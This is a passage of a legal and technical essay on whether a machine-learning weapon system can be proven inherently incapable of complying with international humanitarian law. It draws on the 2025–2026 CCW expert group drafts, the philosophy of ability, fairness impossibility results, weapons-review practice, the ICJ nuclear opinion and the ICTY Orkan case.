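# Can a learned system be shown to be inherently incapable of compliant behaviour?

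## The rules that ban systems incapable of compliance

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. Diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their main concern is how the weapons fit with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and, among other things, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants.

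The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS is the body in which states hold these talks. The 18 December version of its draft, *Rolling text* (2025), contains a short list of prohibitions. The first prohibits the use "in all circumstances" of any LAWS that by its nature causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, that is "inherently indiscriminate", or that is "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL".

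The last clause is the difficult one to apply when the weapon's behaviour comes from training on data. Someone has to prove that the weapon is unable to comply, and a record of failures shows only that it has not complied so far. An official conclusion that a weapon is unable to comply is an incapacity finding, and the draft contains no method for reaching one.

### A ban on the weapon and a ban on a use of it

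The next paragraph of the draft looks similar, but it concerns a particular use of a weapon rather than the weapon itself, as the first rule does. It prohibits the use of LAWS whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires, "in the circumstances of their use".

An imaginary drone homes in on vehicles with the heat signature of a tank. A commander may well be able to foresee what it will hit over a stretch of desert that an army has watched for days, with no civilian traffic, but not over a town full of buses and delivery lorries. The second rule forbids the town mission but not the desert mission. The first rule would ground the drone everywhere, so one ordinary lawful use, such as the desert mission, is enough to show that this rule does not apply.

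The draft's provision on legal reviews, the internal checks that states run on new weapons, makes the same split by asking reviewers to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's employment "in some or all circumstances". A finding that a system is incapable of compliance falls under "all". Earlier in the talks, a former chair's list of possible points of agreement put the two ideas in one sentence. The list, which appears in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, treats as unlawful both weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires and weapons that nobody can otherwise use in accordance with it.

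Not every government thinks the separation useful. On 3 September 2026 the United States told the Group that it had long-standing technical concerns about the paragraph on effects, and that the paragraph overlapped with the ban before it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records the exchange. The rules do overlap, since a weapon with effects that no one could ever anticipate, anywhere, would break both, but they require very different evidence. A reviewer needs to know about only one place, one time and one set of targets to stop a mission, but banning the weapon for good requires knowing about all the places, times and targets for which anyone might properly want it.

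Two remarks in the United Nations transcript of the same session bear on how wide that last group is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to uphold IHL, said that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Singapore said that the legal standard looks forward and does not demand perfect prediction, and that lawyers assess a weapon's effects by its normal, intended or expected use in combat. Singapore was discussing a different paragraph, but if reviewers applied the same standard to incapacity, a weapon that fails in every use its owners expect would still count as incapable of compliance, even if it had a contrived harmless use, such as firing the drone at an empty test range.

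### From the draft to the November 2026 conference

The talks go back to 2013, when the treaty's members agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The most recent phase ran from 2024 to 2026 under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He put forward a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of discussion, and called it his "best guess" in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. He later told the treaty's members that the Group had met formally for 30 days over the three years and that the rolling text had guided its work for the last two and a half years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

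The word "prohibited" was in dispute from early on. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* recounts that Russia called a framework of prohibitions and regulations premature and doubted that the word was needed to achieve the goals of a prohibition. On 3 September 2026, the day before the Group finished, Russia proposed changing the ban in paragraph 31 of the draft final report from "prohibited in all circumstances to use" to "must not be used", which it presented as a matter of style. India sympathised. Norway, Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru wanted to keep the prohibition, mostly because they favour a two-tier approach in which states ban some systems outright and regulate the rest. The United States had no objection in substance and asked for "that" in place of "which".

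None of the nine delegations that spoke on the paragraph that afternoon asked what "incapable" means or who would decide. The clause was probably the least controversial part of the text, perhaps because every government can agree that weapons that cannot be used lawfully should not be used, as long as nobody has to identify them.

The Group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. The words quoted above come from the December draft, and the adopted wording may differ. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a rolling text of 5 June and draft reports of 7 July and 3 September between the two. The United States read part of the incapacity clause aloud when it made its point about grammar, so the clause was still there on 3 September. Shortly before the adoption, according to that day's UN transcript, Türkiye listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those that use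 the word "must", which suggests that the Russian phrasing was adopted. The paragraph on effects was more contested. Russia wanted to add a passage on risk assessment, the United States wanted significant edits, and the chair set the paragraph aside for further work.

The December draft also had a rule against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL", except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. Ukraine asked whether this was the "never under any circumstances" duty found in treaties on weapons of mass destruction or a new standard whose limits were still to be settled (United Nations transcript, 2 September). The chair removed the paragraph the next morning. He explained, according to that morning's United Nations transcript, that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that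 he feared "should" would water down existing obligations. Germany, Chile and several others recorded their regret. A ban on manufacture would have forced states to address incapacity while a weapon was still in development. With only a ban on use, they can build and stockpile the weapon first, although states party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must already review new weapons during development.

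The report then went to the treaty's Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

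The incapacity rule is for now an agreed element of a possible future instrument, and its legal force is undecided. But the question of proof arises before 2028, because a government lawyer who reviews an autonomous weapon next month faces much the same problem with or without a treaty. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the "must" paragraphs reflect obligations that states already have, each to the extent of its own commitments. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) likewise ties the paragraph on effects to IHL's existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

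### What a trained model is

A learned system's behaviour comes largely from a model trained on data, rather than from rules that people wrote by hand. The model is usually a neural network, which uses a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, to turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as a score for "tank". The numbers the network multiplies by are called its weights, and they range from thousands in a small network to billions in a large one.

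Before training, the weights are random and the scores mean nothing. Training is a loop. A program feeds the network an example for which people already know the right answer, and measures how far off the network's answer is. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and nudges each weight in the direction that makes the error smaller. If *w* stands for all the weights together and *L*(*w*) for the average error on the examples, one step of the loop replaces *w* with

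*w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

where ∇*L*(*w*) is the list of slopes, one per weight, that show how the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The loop may run millions of times. When it stops, the weights stay as they are unless someone trains the model further.

Engineers write the training loop, choose the network's architecture and collect the examples, but nobody writes code describing what a tank or a soldier with raised hands looks like. The model's response to a surrendering soldier follows from its weights, and every example in the training data may have influenced that response. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to tell from the printout what the weapon will do.

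The model is also only one part of what a soldier would use. A configuration is a model together with its prompts (written instructions, for models that take them), tools, sensors, safeguards and settings. Suppose the imaginary drone fires when its score for "tank" exceeds 0.6. Someone could raise the threshold to 0.99, add a second camera, or install a block on firing within two kilometres of a hospital. The weights would stay the same, but the weapon might behave very differently. A test of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a finding that the system is incapable of compliance has to cover every permitted configuration.

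It may even be unclear where the system ends. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report characterises a LAWS by what it can do: the term covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, while no human operates the system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari describes networks in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another confirms it and a third unit fires, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. In his view, it is not always possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. A single demonstration can be enough to show that a system is capable of engaging a target, and so falls under the report, but not that it is incapable of doing so lawfully.

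The December draft mentions machine learning by name only once, in a measure meant to stop a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Changes that people make fall under a separate provision, on new reviews of weapons after significant modification. On 3 September the United States said it could not accept that provision, and Russia wanted it removed. The United Kingdom objected that the text had states review whether the modification complied with IHL, when they should review how it affected the system's ability to be used in compliance. The British point is right for learned systems, because a software update can replace every weight, and a finding about the earlier model may then be little evidence about the new one.

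### Why a simple device is an easier case

A pressure plate sets off a charge when more than a certain weight rests on it. An engineer can draw the whole mechanism on one sheet of paper and see, without any testing, that force is the only input and that the plate therefore cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer of the same weight. People can still argue about whether a fence around the field would make using the plate lawful, but the plate's own limits are certain and will not change.

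A learned system has no such drawing. The code that runs the network is short and describes the arithmetic, but the behaviour depends on the weights. Nobody can try every input either, because a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. The images from a military camera also carry some information about who is a civilian (clothing, posture, what a person is holding), so the short argument that settles the matter for the plate does not apply, at least not in that form. If the drone fails to recognise surrender in a thousand trials, it may lack the ability. But the threshold may also have been wrong, the camera may have been poor, or the training examples may have included too few surrendering soldiers, and people can change each of these.

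### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

When facts are this hard to establish, much depends on two legal rules about doubt. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact remains unproven. The standard of proof determines how strong the proof must be. Common standards are "more likely than not" in civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" for criminal convictions.

The burden and standard of proof can determine whether a state may use a weapon, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose a reviewer has weighed all the evidence and thinks it 60% likely that the weapon cannot comply. If objectors must prove incapacity as more likely than not, they win and the state may not use the weapon. If they must prove it to 90%, they lose and the weapon goes into service. If the developer must instead prove that the weapon *can* comply, as more likely than not, the developer loses, because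 the reviewer thinks this only 40% likely. These figures are only an illustration, since courts rarely attach numbers to these standards. Where there is no useful evidence, the side that bears the burden loses.

The December draft does not assign a burden of proof or set a standard of proof. It leaves legal reviews to states, so the government that reviews a weapon will often be the one that ordered it. The draft encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and Türkiye placed on record that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data. An outside critic might therefore have to prove incapacity without access to the weapon, its model weights or its training data.

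Whoever has the burden of proof, the evidence can come from physical and informational limits on what a system can sense and do, test results, attempts to draw out abilities that the tests missed, inspection of the model's internals, and mathematical proof.

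## What a finding of incapacity has to establish

Suppose an army's drone patrols a road, examines each vehicle and attacks military trucks. Ambulances, which IHL protects, use the same road, and some are built on the same chassis as the trucks. A critic who says the drone "can't comply with the law" might mean any of three things, which need very different amounts of evidence.

Write *c* for a configuration that the owner is permitted to use, and *e* for a set of operating conditions, such as a stretch of road at a certain time of day. Let *p*(*c*, *e*) be how often the drone meets the legal requirement while doing its job, in configuration *c* and conditions *e*. Let *t* be the pass rate, the lowest frequency that the rule accepts. The critic might then mean:

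- The drone does not always comply. For some *c* and some *e*, *p*(*c*, *e*) is below 100%.
- The drone is incapable of complying. For every *c* and every *e*, *p*(*c*, *e*) is below *t*.
- Nobody has shown that the drone complies. There is no *c* and *e* for which anyone has established that *p*(*c*, *e*) reaches *t*.

One attack on an ambulance proves that the drone does not always comply. Hardly any system would meet that standard for long, and human soldiers make mistakes too. A drone that attacks 1% of the ambulances it encounters has a 63% chance of attacking at least one of the next hundred (1 − 0.99^100).

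Incapacity is much harder to prove, because a single combination of *c* and *e* in which the drone reaches *t* refutes it.

The statement that nobody has shown compliance is about what people know, so it requires no evidence about the drone. It is true of every untested drone, including those that would comply. It is still enough for an objector to win a case if the owner bears the burden of proof.

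A drone that is incapable of complying with the law will sooner or later break it in use, and nobody will be able to show that the drone complies. Incapacity therefore implies the other two claims, which is probably why people treat all three as interchangeable, but those two claims do not imply incapacity.

### How the claims get mixed up

Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) announced a report that found autonomous weapons "would contravene" the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy. On the right to life, Human Rights Watch argues that because the weapons "could not identify subtle cues of human behavior" and could not talk to a person to defuse a situation, their use of force "would be arbitrary and unlawful". This argument starts from incapacity and ends in a prediction about every use. On armed conflict, Human Rights Watch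 makes the weaker claim that the weapons "would face similar challenges complying" with IHL, which they may overcome. The passages concern different bodies of law, which justifies some of the difference, but a reader could easily think that the report had established incapacity under IHL.

Other arguments start from a different property, unpredictability. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that one delegation wanted to prohibit "unpredictable systems". But a machine that chooses at random between two lawful actions is unpredictable and always complies, so unpredictability does not establish incapacity. Predictability does not ensure compliance either, since a pressure plate is entirely predictable and may never comply.

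In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) assessed a proposal to design AI agents that obey the law, and objected that nobody has a robust method to guarantee in advance that they will. The objection seems right, but it concerns only the lack of a guarantee. Because Hernandez Delgado presents it as a problem of technical feasibility, readers could easily conclude that lawful behaviour is itself infeasible.

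The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The claim in its title is about what machines should not do, and it could hold even for a machine that never made a mistake, so anyone persuaded by it does not need a finding of incapacity.

### Four things to fix first

To test the incapacity claim, someone must first specify the boundary of the system, the operating conditions, the requirement and the pass rate. The drone example shows how much the result depends on these choices. The drone's job is to attack military trucks. The invented figures below give the share of ambulances it leaves alone when its operators set the firing threshold so that it still attacks half of the military trucks it sees.

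| | Low flight by day | High flight at night |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | 70% |
| Model with radio filter | 99.5% | 97% |

The radio filter blocks fire at any vehicle that transmits an ambulance's identification signal, and it saves nine of every ten ambulances that the model would have attacked. Suppose the drone must spare at least 99% of ambulances that carry the red cross or another protective emblem. It meets this requirement in one of the four cells, by day with the filter. The drone is therefore not incapable of compliance, although the other three uses would be unlawful.

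**The boundary.** If the reviewer counts only the model's weights as the system, the filter is excluded, the best figure is 95% and the drone counts as incapable. The law gives some reason to draw the boundary more widely. The GGE on LAWS records in its December draft that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". Strictly speaking, then, a set of weights neither complies with IHL nor breaks it. The people who use the weapon do, and they use the whole weapon. It is less clear whether the system should include human checks. An officer who looked at every image and vetoed bad strikes might save as many ambulances as the filter, but a drone that needs an officer's approval for each attack may no longer count as a LAWS.

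The boundary also needs a date, because updates can make a finding outdated. Marino and Lane (2026) point out in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that AI systems now routinely contain dozens of models, often from outside suppliers, and may change before human assessors finish evaluating them.

**The operating conditions.** If the army bought the drone only for high flights at night, the best figure is 97% and the drone is again incapable, perhaps because a thermal camera at that height shows too little difference between the vehicles. If the reviewer adds a road that the army would normally patrol but ambulances never use, the drone meets the standard there without telling vehicles apart.

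A list of realistic uses would help with this. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) introduces a compendium of scenarios from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that examines the difficulties of complying with IHL in concrete situations. If the drone passed even one scenario, that would refute incapacity. Failing all of them would prove incapacity only if the list included every use the rule covers.

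**The requirement.** IHL protects an ambulance because of the work it does, and the emblem only helps others to recognise it. Suppose a third of the ambulances in this war carry neither emblem nor transmitter, because their crews fear that these attract fire, and the drone spares only half of those. The best rate at which it spares ambulances then falls from 99.5% for marked ambulances to about 83% for all ambulances, so it is capable of meeting a requirement that covers only marked ambulances but incapable of meeting one that covers them all.

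Hernandez Delgado describes a similar choice between the letter and the spirit of the law. A system that follows the letter may defeat the rule's purpose, but one that follows the spirit must work out what that purpose is, which brings back the disputes about values that the wording was supposed to avoid. Reviewers will be tempted to test for emblems because they are easy to count. The requirement may also depend on what the owner declares. Marino and Lane note that under the European Union's AI Act, a system's intended use determines which set of rules applies to it.

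**The pass rate.** At 99% the drone is capable of compliance, and at 99.9% it is not. IHL contains no such number.

AI researchers also have to choose a threshold, and they usually choose a very low one. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) treats a question as within a model's reach if the model answers it correctly more than once in 100 or once in 1,000 tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classes a task as effectively impossible for a model if its success rate is below about 2.3%. These thresholds make sense for mathematics problems, where someone can throw away the wrong answers. A model with a 2% chance per try has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 tries. All four cells in the table would meet these thresholds too, but a drone cannot take back a missile after a wrong try.

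A drone that spares 99.5% of ambulances can recognise ambulances. If the rule requires 99.9%, the drone is not reliable enough, but it is incapable only in the sense that it cannot meet that threshold. If a finding of incapacity omits the threshold, readers cannot tell whether the drone is unable to recognise ambulances or does not do so reliably enough.

Different kinds of failure can also produce the same average. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. In one case the model solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. In another it solves nine tasks at least once but none of them all four times. Both patterns can produce 24 successes in 40 attempts. Similarly, a figure of 90% for the drone might mean that every ambulance runs a one-in-ten risk of attack, or that the drone always attacks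 one make of ambulance and never any other. The owner could deal with the second problem by keeping the drone away from places where that make is in service.

### A system that does nothing

The operators can also raise the firing threshold so high that the drone never fires. It then spares every ambulance, day or night, with or without the filter. If the requirement is only a prohibition ("do not attack ambulances"), the drone complies, and so would any weapon that can be switched off. No weapon would then count as incapable of compliance, and a ban on incapable weapons would prohibit nothing.

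This is why the definition of *p*(*c*, *e*) includes doing the job. The draft rule arguably includes it too, because it covers systems incapable of being *used* in compliance, and an army that leaves a drone switched off is not using it. But the draft does not state how much of the job the weapon must do, and this can change the verdict as easily as the other settings can. If the drone had to attack 90% of the trucks instead of half, the operators would have to lower the threshold, more ambulances would be hit, and the best cell might drop below 99%. If attacking one truck in twenty were enough, the operators could raise the threshold, and the drone might pass at night too. The weapon's opponents will want a more demanding job than its manufacturer will. The fairest standard is probably the use for which the state acquired the weapon, because the state wrote that down before anyone was arguing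 about incapacity.

A reviewer cannot disregard abstention. A drone that holds fire in uncertain cases acts as a careful soldier would, and abstaining may be the only way some systems can comply.

The difficulty disappears where the law requires action, because the job is then already part of the requirement. For instance, parties to a conflict must search for and collect the wounded, and a rescue drone that never leaves its hangar does nothing to fulfil that duty.

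### What it is to be unable

Philosophers have long disagreed about what "can" means, mostly as applied to people. On the conditional analysis, saying that a person can do something means that she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out counterexamples in both directions. A good golfer may try an easy putt and miss, but she can still make such putts, so a failure does not establish inability. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. She would take one if she chose to, but she is unable to take one because she cannot bring herself to choose to. Some later philosophers analyse an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this version inherits some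 of the old problems.

The modal analysis holds that someone can do a thing if she does it in at least one possible situation of the relevant kind. Being unable to do it then means failing in every relevant situation, which is close to the formula for incapacity, so the verdict depends on which situations count as relevant. Anthony Kenny raised two objections that apply rather well to weapons. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Likewise, one lucky success should not defeat a finding of incapacity. Kenny also observed that he could pick a card that was red or black from a face-down pack, but could not pick a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, a drone that reliably hits vehicles but cannot tell trucks from ambulances can follow an order to hit one or the other, but not an order to hit a truck.

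On Romy Jaster's account, having an ability requires succeeding in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the agent intends to act. This is probably the most useful version for a regulator because it makes the pass rate explicit. It also allows for a good golfer who sometimes misses and a poor darts player who sometimes hits the target by luck.

Philosophers also distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player without a racket or ball has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve now. The draft's ban on a weapon concerns something like a general inability, and its rule on particular uses concerns something like a specific one.

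All this assumes someone who tries or intends, and the encyclopedia uses the word "ability" only for agents. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to machines. They identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat prompts, filters and other additions as background conditions. They start from a view they attribute to most practitioners, that a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of background conditions. They think this view credits models with too many capabilities. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error, but only because he has memorised the labels or is sorting worn vases from well-kept ones. The drone might likewise have learned that the ambulances in its training pictures stood on paved roads.

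So they add a condition. A model has a capability if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds *whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task*. They call this "trying", without implying that the model wants anything. They propose testing for it by checking whether the output changes when an evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the evaluator changes something irrelevant. For example, replacing the ambulance in an image with a truck should change the drone's response, but replacing the asphalt with gravel should not.

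A drone that never fires fails this test because it responds to the truck and the ambulance in the same way. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs of that kind, so the drone's failure to fire is not evidence that it can tell the vehicles apart, or that it can't. The same holds for a language model that declines to answer, so evaluators have to look for conditions in which it attempts the task. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), direct requests drew out, in 80–87% of trials, a kind of content that the models otherwise tended not to express.

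Harding and Sharadin's account faces a hard case similar to Lehrer's. If training worked so well that no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech, most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest repairing the account by asking whether some action practically available to the model would lead to the result.

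Their procedure has the same asymmetry as the incapacity claim. A model counts as able if it succeeds reliably in *some* set of background conditions, and unable if there is no such set. But the evaluator tries only "several" sets, so a finding of inability also covers conditions that nobody tried.

Harding and Sharadin also allow for abilities that exist only in a particular deployment. An auctioneer could safely employ Kevin if Kevin had memorised every vase that came up for sale. A harmful model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to do harm, but the combined system lacks it. The drone's filter does the reverse, giving the combined system an ability to comply that the model lacks. For legal purposes, the deployed system's ability seems the right one to examine, and a shortcut that works throughout the permitted conditions is good enough.

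Some researchers would look for the capability inside the network. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts two definitions of capability. Under the first, a model has a capability if its outputs approximate the right function over a stated domain of inputs. Under the second, it has the capability if any circuit in the network could compute that function, even if the circuit is never active. Inability is much harder to prove under the second definition, because a model could fail every test and still contain a dormant circuit that could compute the function.

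### Rules that nobody could meet

Sometimes a system fails in every configuration because the requirement is impossible, and the clearest examples come from research on fairness. Some courts use a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) studied three conditions for such scores to treat two groups of people fairly. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% are arrested again. The average score of people who will be arrested again should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who will not.

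Take two groups of 100 people, in which 50 and 20 people respectively will be arrested again. Let *x* be the average score of those who will be and *y* the average score of those who will not, with the same values in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people arrested again, so

50*x* + 50*y* = 50 and 20*x* + 80*y* = 20.

These simplify to *x* + *y* = 1 and *x* + 4*y* = 1, which are both true only if *y* = 0 and *x* = 1. Everyone who will be arrested again must therefore score 100% and everyone else 0%, which is perfect prediction.

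Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same re-arrest rate. Even nearly satisfying them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. When the rates are equal, giving everyone the same score satisfies all three conditions but gives the judge no information, so the system that does nothing passes here too.

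Alexandra Chouldechova reached a companion result for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a tool flags people in the same two groups as high-risk. In each group, it flags 80% of those who will be arrested again, and 80% of the people it flags are arrested again. In the group with 50 re-arrests, it flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who are not re-arrested, or 20%. In the group with 20 re-arrests, it flags 20 people, 16 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 4 of the 80 who are not re-arrested, or 5%. The false alarm rates differ by a factor of four, and better engineering cannot equalise them while both 80% figures hold in each group and the groups' re-arrest rates differ.

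A regulator who required equality on all of these measures could correctly conclude that a given risk tool was incapable of complying. But the same proof applies to every other tool and, as Kleinberg and colleagues emphasise, to human decision-makers. The failure follows from the rule and the facts about the two groups and is not inherent in the tool, so a ban would only transfer the decisions to judges who would break the same rule. A reviewer can check for this by asking whether the proof would still hold if a different system or a person replaced the tool.

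This problem affects the prohibitions in IHL less, because a soldier or drone that cannot tell an ambulance from a truck can always hold fire, whereas a court has to decide whether to grant bail.

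## How weapons law decides that a weapon is unlawful by nature

The main written form of the legal test for weapons that cannot be used lawfully is Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it meets one of three conditions and, as a consequence, is of a nature to strike military targets and civilians without distinction. The three conditions are: the attacker does not direct the attack at a specific military objective; the attack employs a weapon or method that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective"; or it employs one whose effects "cannot be limited" as the treaty requires.

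A weapon is unlawful by nature if it cannot be directed at a particular target or if its effects cannot be contained. Firing a precise missile at a crowded market is unlawful because of the choice of target, not because of the missile. During the Second World War, Japan released thousands of bomb-carrying balloons to drift across the Pacific, and nobody could direct them at a particular target in North America. A contagious disease can be released inside an enemy barracks, but the army that releases it cannot stop it from spreading to the next town.

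Article 51(4) regulates individual attacks. Customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice, also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) defines these as weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires. Lawyers therefore use almost the same words to condemn a single attack and to condemn a weapon permanently, so the two judgments are easy to confuse.

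### Normal and expected use

Article 36 of the same treaty obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its employment "in some or all circumstances". If the law would prohibit only some uses, the reviewer can approve the weapon but should attach conditions. The army should write these into its operating procedures or its rules of engagement, the orders that set out when soldiers may fire. The ICRC's example is a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which an army may be unable to use lawfully against military targets among civilians.

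Reviewers consider a weapon in the circumstances of its normal or expected use. A soldier can shoot a prisoner with any rifle, so if reviewers had to consider every possible use, they would find an unlawful one for every weapon. For this reason, the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty, which the guide quotes, says that states need not foresee all possible misuses. The same limit excludes contrived harmless uses, such as firing at an empty test range.

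Reviewers can partly establish a weapon's expected use from records. The guide tells them to consider military doctrine, tactics and operating procedures as well as the weapon's design, and technical data including the failure rate of the targeting mechanism. It sets no maximum failure rate. It also calls for a new review when evidence emerges about the weapon's performance during or after procurement. This is important for a learned system because its failures in the field may be the first sign that the training examples left something out.

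### Who conducts the review and who sees it

Each state reviews its own weapons. Some delegates at the conference that drafted the treaty proposed an international committee to review them, but the treaty did not create one. The ICRC says the duty to review arguably binds all states, including those outside the treaty, because no state can be sure of obeying the law with weapons it has not checked. In 2006 the ICRC knew of only a limited number of states that had set up a review procedure.

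Six states had shown the ICRC their procedures by then. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States made a single senior legal official responsible, with advice from specialists. The defence ministry had created the procedure in five of the six states. Sweden's government appointed the members of its committee, which included an international lawyer from the foreign ministry. France and the United Kingdom told the ICRC that they reviewed weapons under internal defence ministry instructions, but did not share the instructions.

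A state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review and may not rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government. The ICRC recommends that reviewers have the power to demand more information and order tests. US Army rules already required developers to run experiments when the reviewing lawyer asked for them. A reviewer with such powers could have a drone flown past ambulances at night, which no outside critic could do.

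Other parties to the treaty may ask a state about its review procedure, but Article 36 does not require the state to publish its findings about a particular weapon. So there is no large public body of reviews showing how reviewers establish that a weapon can never comply. Two public decisions by international courts show more of the reasoning.

### Nuclear weapons: a finding the court would not make

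In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". This gave the court an opportunity to find that the most destructive weapons ever built are incapable of lawful use. The court gave its advisory opinion on 8 July 1996.

Much of the opinion points towards such a finding. The judges held that states must never use weapons that are incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets. They also observed that nobody can contain the destructive power of nuclear weapons in space or time, which closely resembles the test of effects that "cannot be limited". They thought the use of such weapons scarcely reconcilable with the law of armed conflict.

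The United Kingdom and other nuclear states countered that some uses would harm few civilians, such as a low-yield strike on warships on the high seas or troops in a thinly populated area. The court noted that none of these states had specified the circumstances that would justify such a use, or shown that a limited use would not escalate into an all-out exchange. It said it had no sufficient basis for deciding whether their view was valid.

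But the court also said that it lacked a sufficient basis to conclude with certainty that using nuclear weapons would necessarily break the law in every circumstance. It then held, by seven votes to seven with the president's casting vote, that their use would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say definitively whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

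The court could not say "never" mainly because of the example of ships at sea. Nobody had proved that such an attack would be lawful, but the court had set itself a standard of certainty, so the possibility was enough. Had the judges asked whether unlawfulness in every realistic use was more likely than not, they might well have answered yes. Three of the seven dissenters, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, thought the weapons unlawful in all circumstances on the material before them. Judge Rosalyn Higgins dissented because she thought a court should not decline to answer the question. She also pointed out that the term "nuclear weapons" covers weapons with different effects. This applies with greater force to "autonomous weapons", a category that runs from a ship's missile defences to a drone that hunts individual people.

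### The Orkan rocket: a finding about one range

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had an easier task, because it was judging two days of shelling. On 2 and 3 May 1995, after Croatia's army launched an offensive against Serb-held territory, Serb forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring more than two hundred. The tribunal tried Milan Martić, the political leader of the Croatian Serbs, for ordering the attack.

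The ICTY's *Rule 61 Decision* (1996), which confirmed the charges while Martić was still at large, acknowledged that no formal provision then prohibited cluster bombs. The prosecution therefore had to rely on the general rules and on evidence of what this rocket could do.

Much of that evidence came from Jozef Poje, a Slovenian artillery officer who had taught the theory of gunnery for years and had fired about 15,000 projectiles. He testified that the prosecution had asked him for technical data and expressly not for a legal opinion (ICTY, 2006). The Orkan is an unguided rocket. Once its motor burns out, the angle of the barrel and the speed it has gained fix its path. Between 800 and 1,000 metres from the target, the warhead opens and scatters 288 bomblets, each with 420 steel pellets, over about two hectares. Poje said that the rocket was meant for soldiers and armoured vehicles outside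 populated areas.

The trial judges based their decision on the rocket's error, which grows with distance and is roughly 1,000 metres in any direction at the maximum range of about 50 kilometres. The launchers stood between 47 and 51 kilometres from Zagreb.

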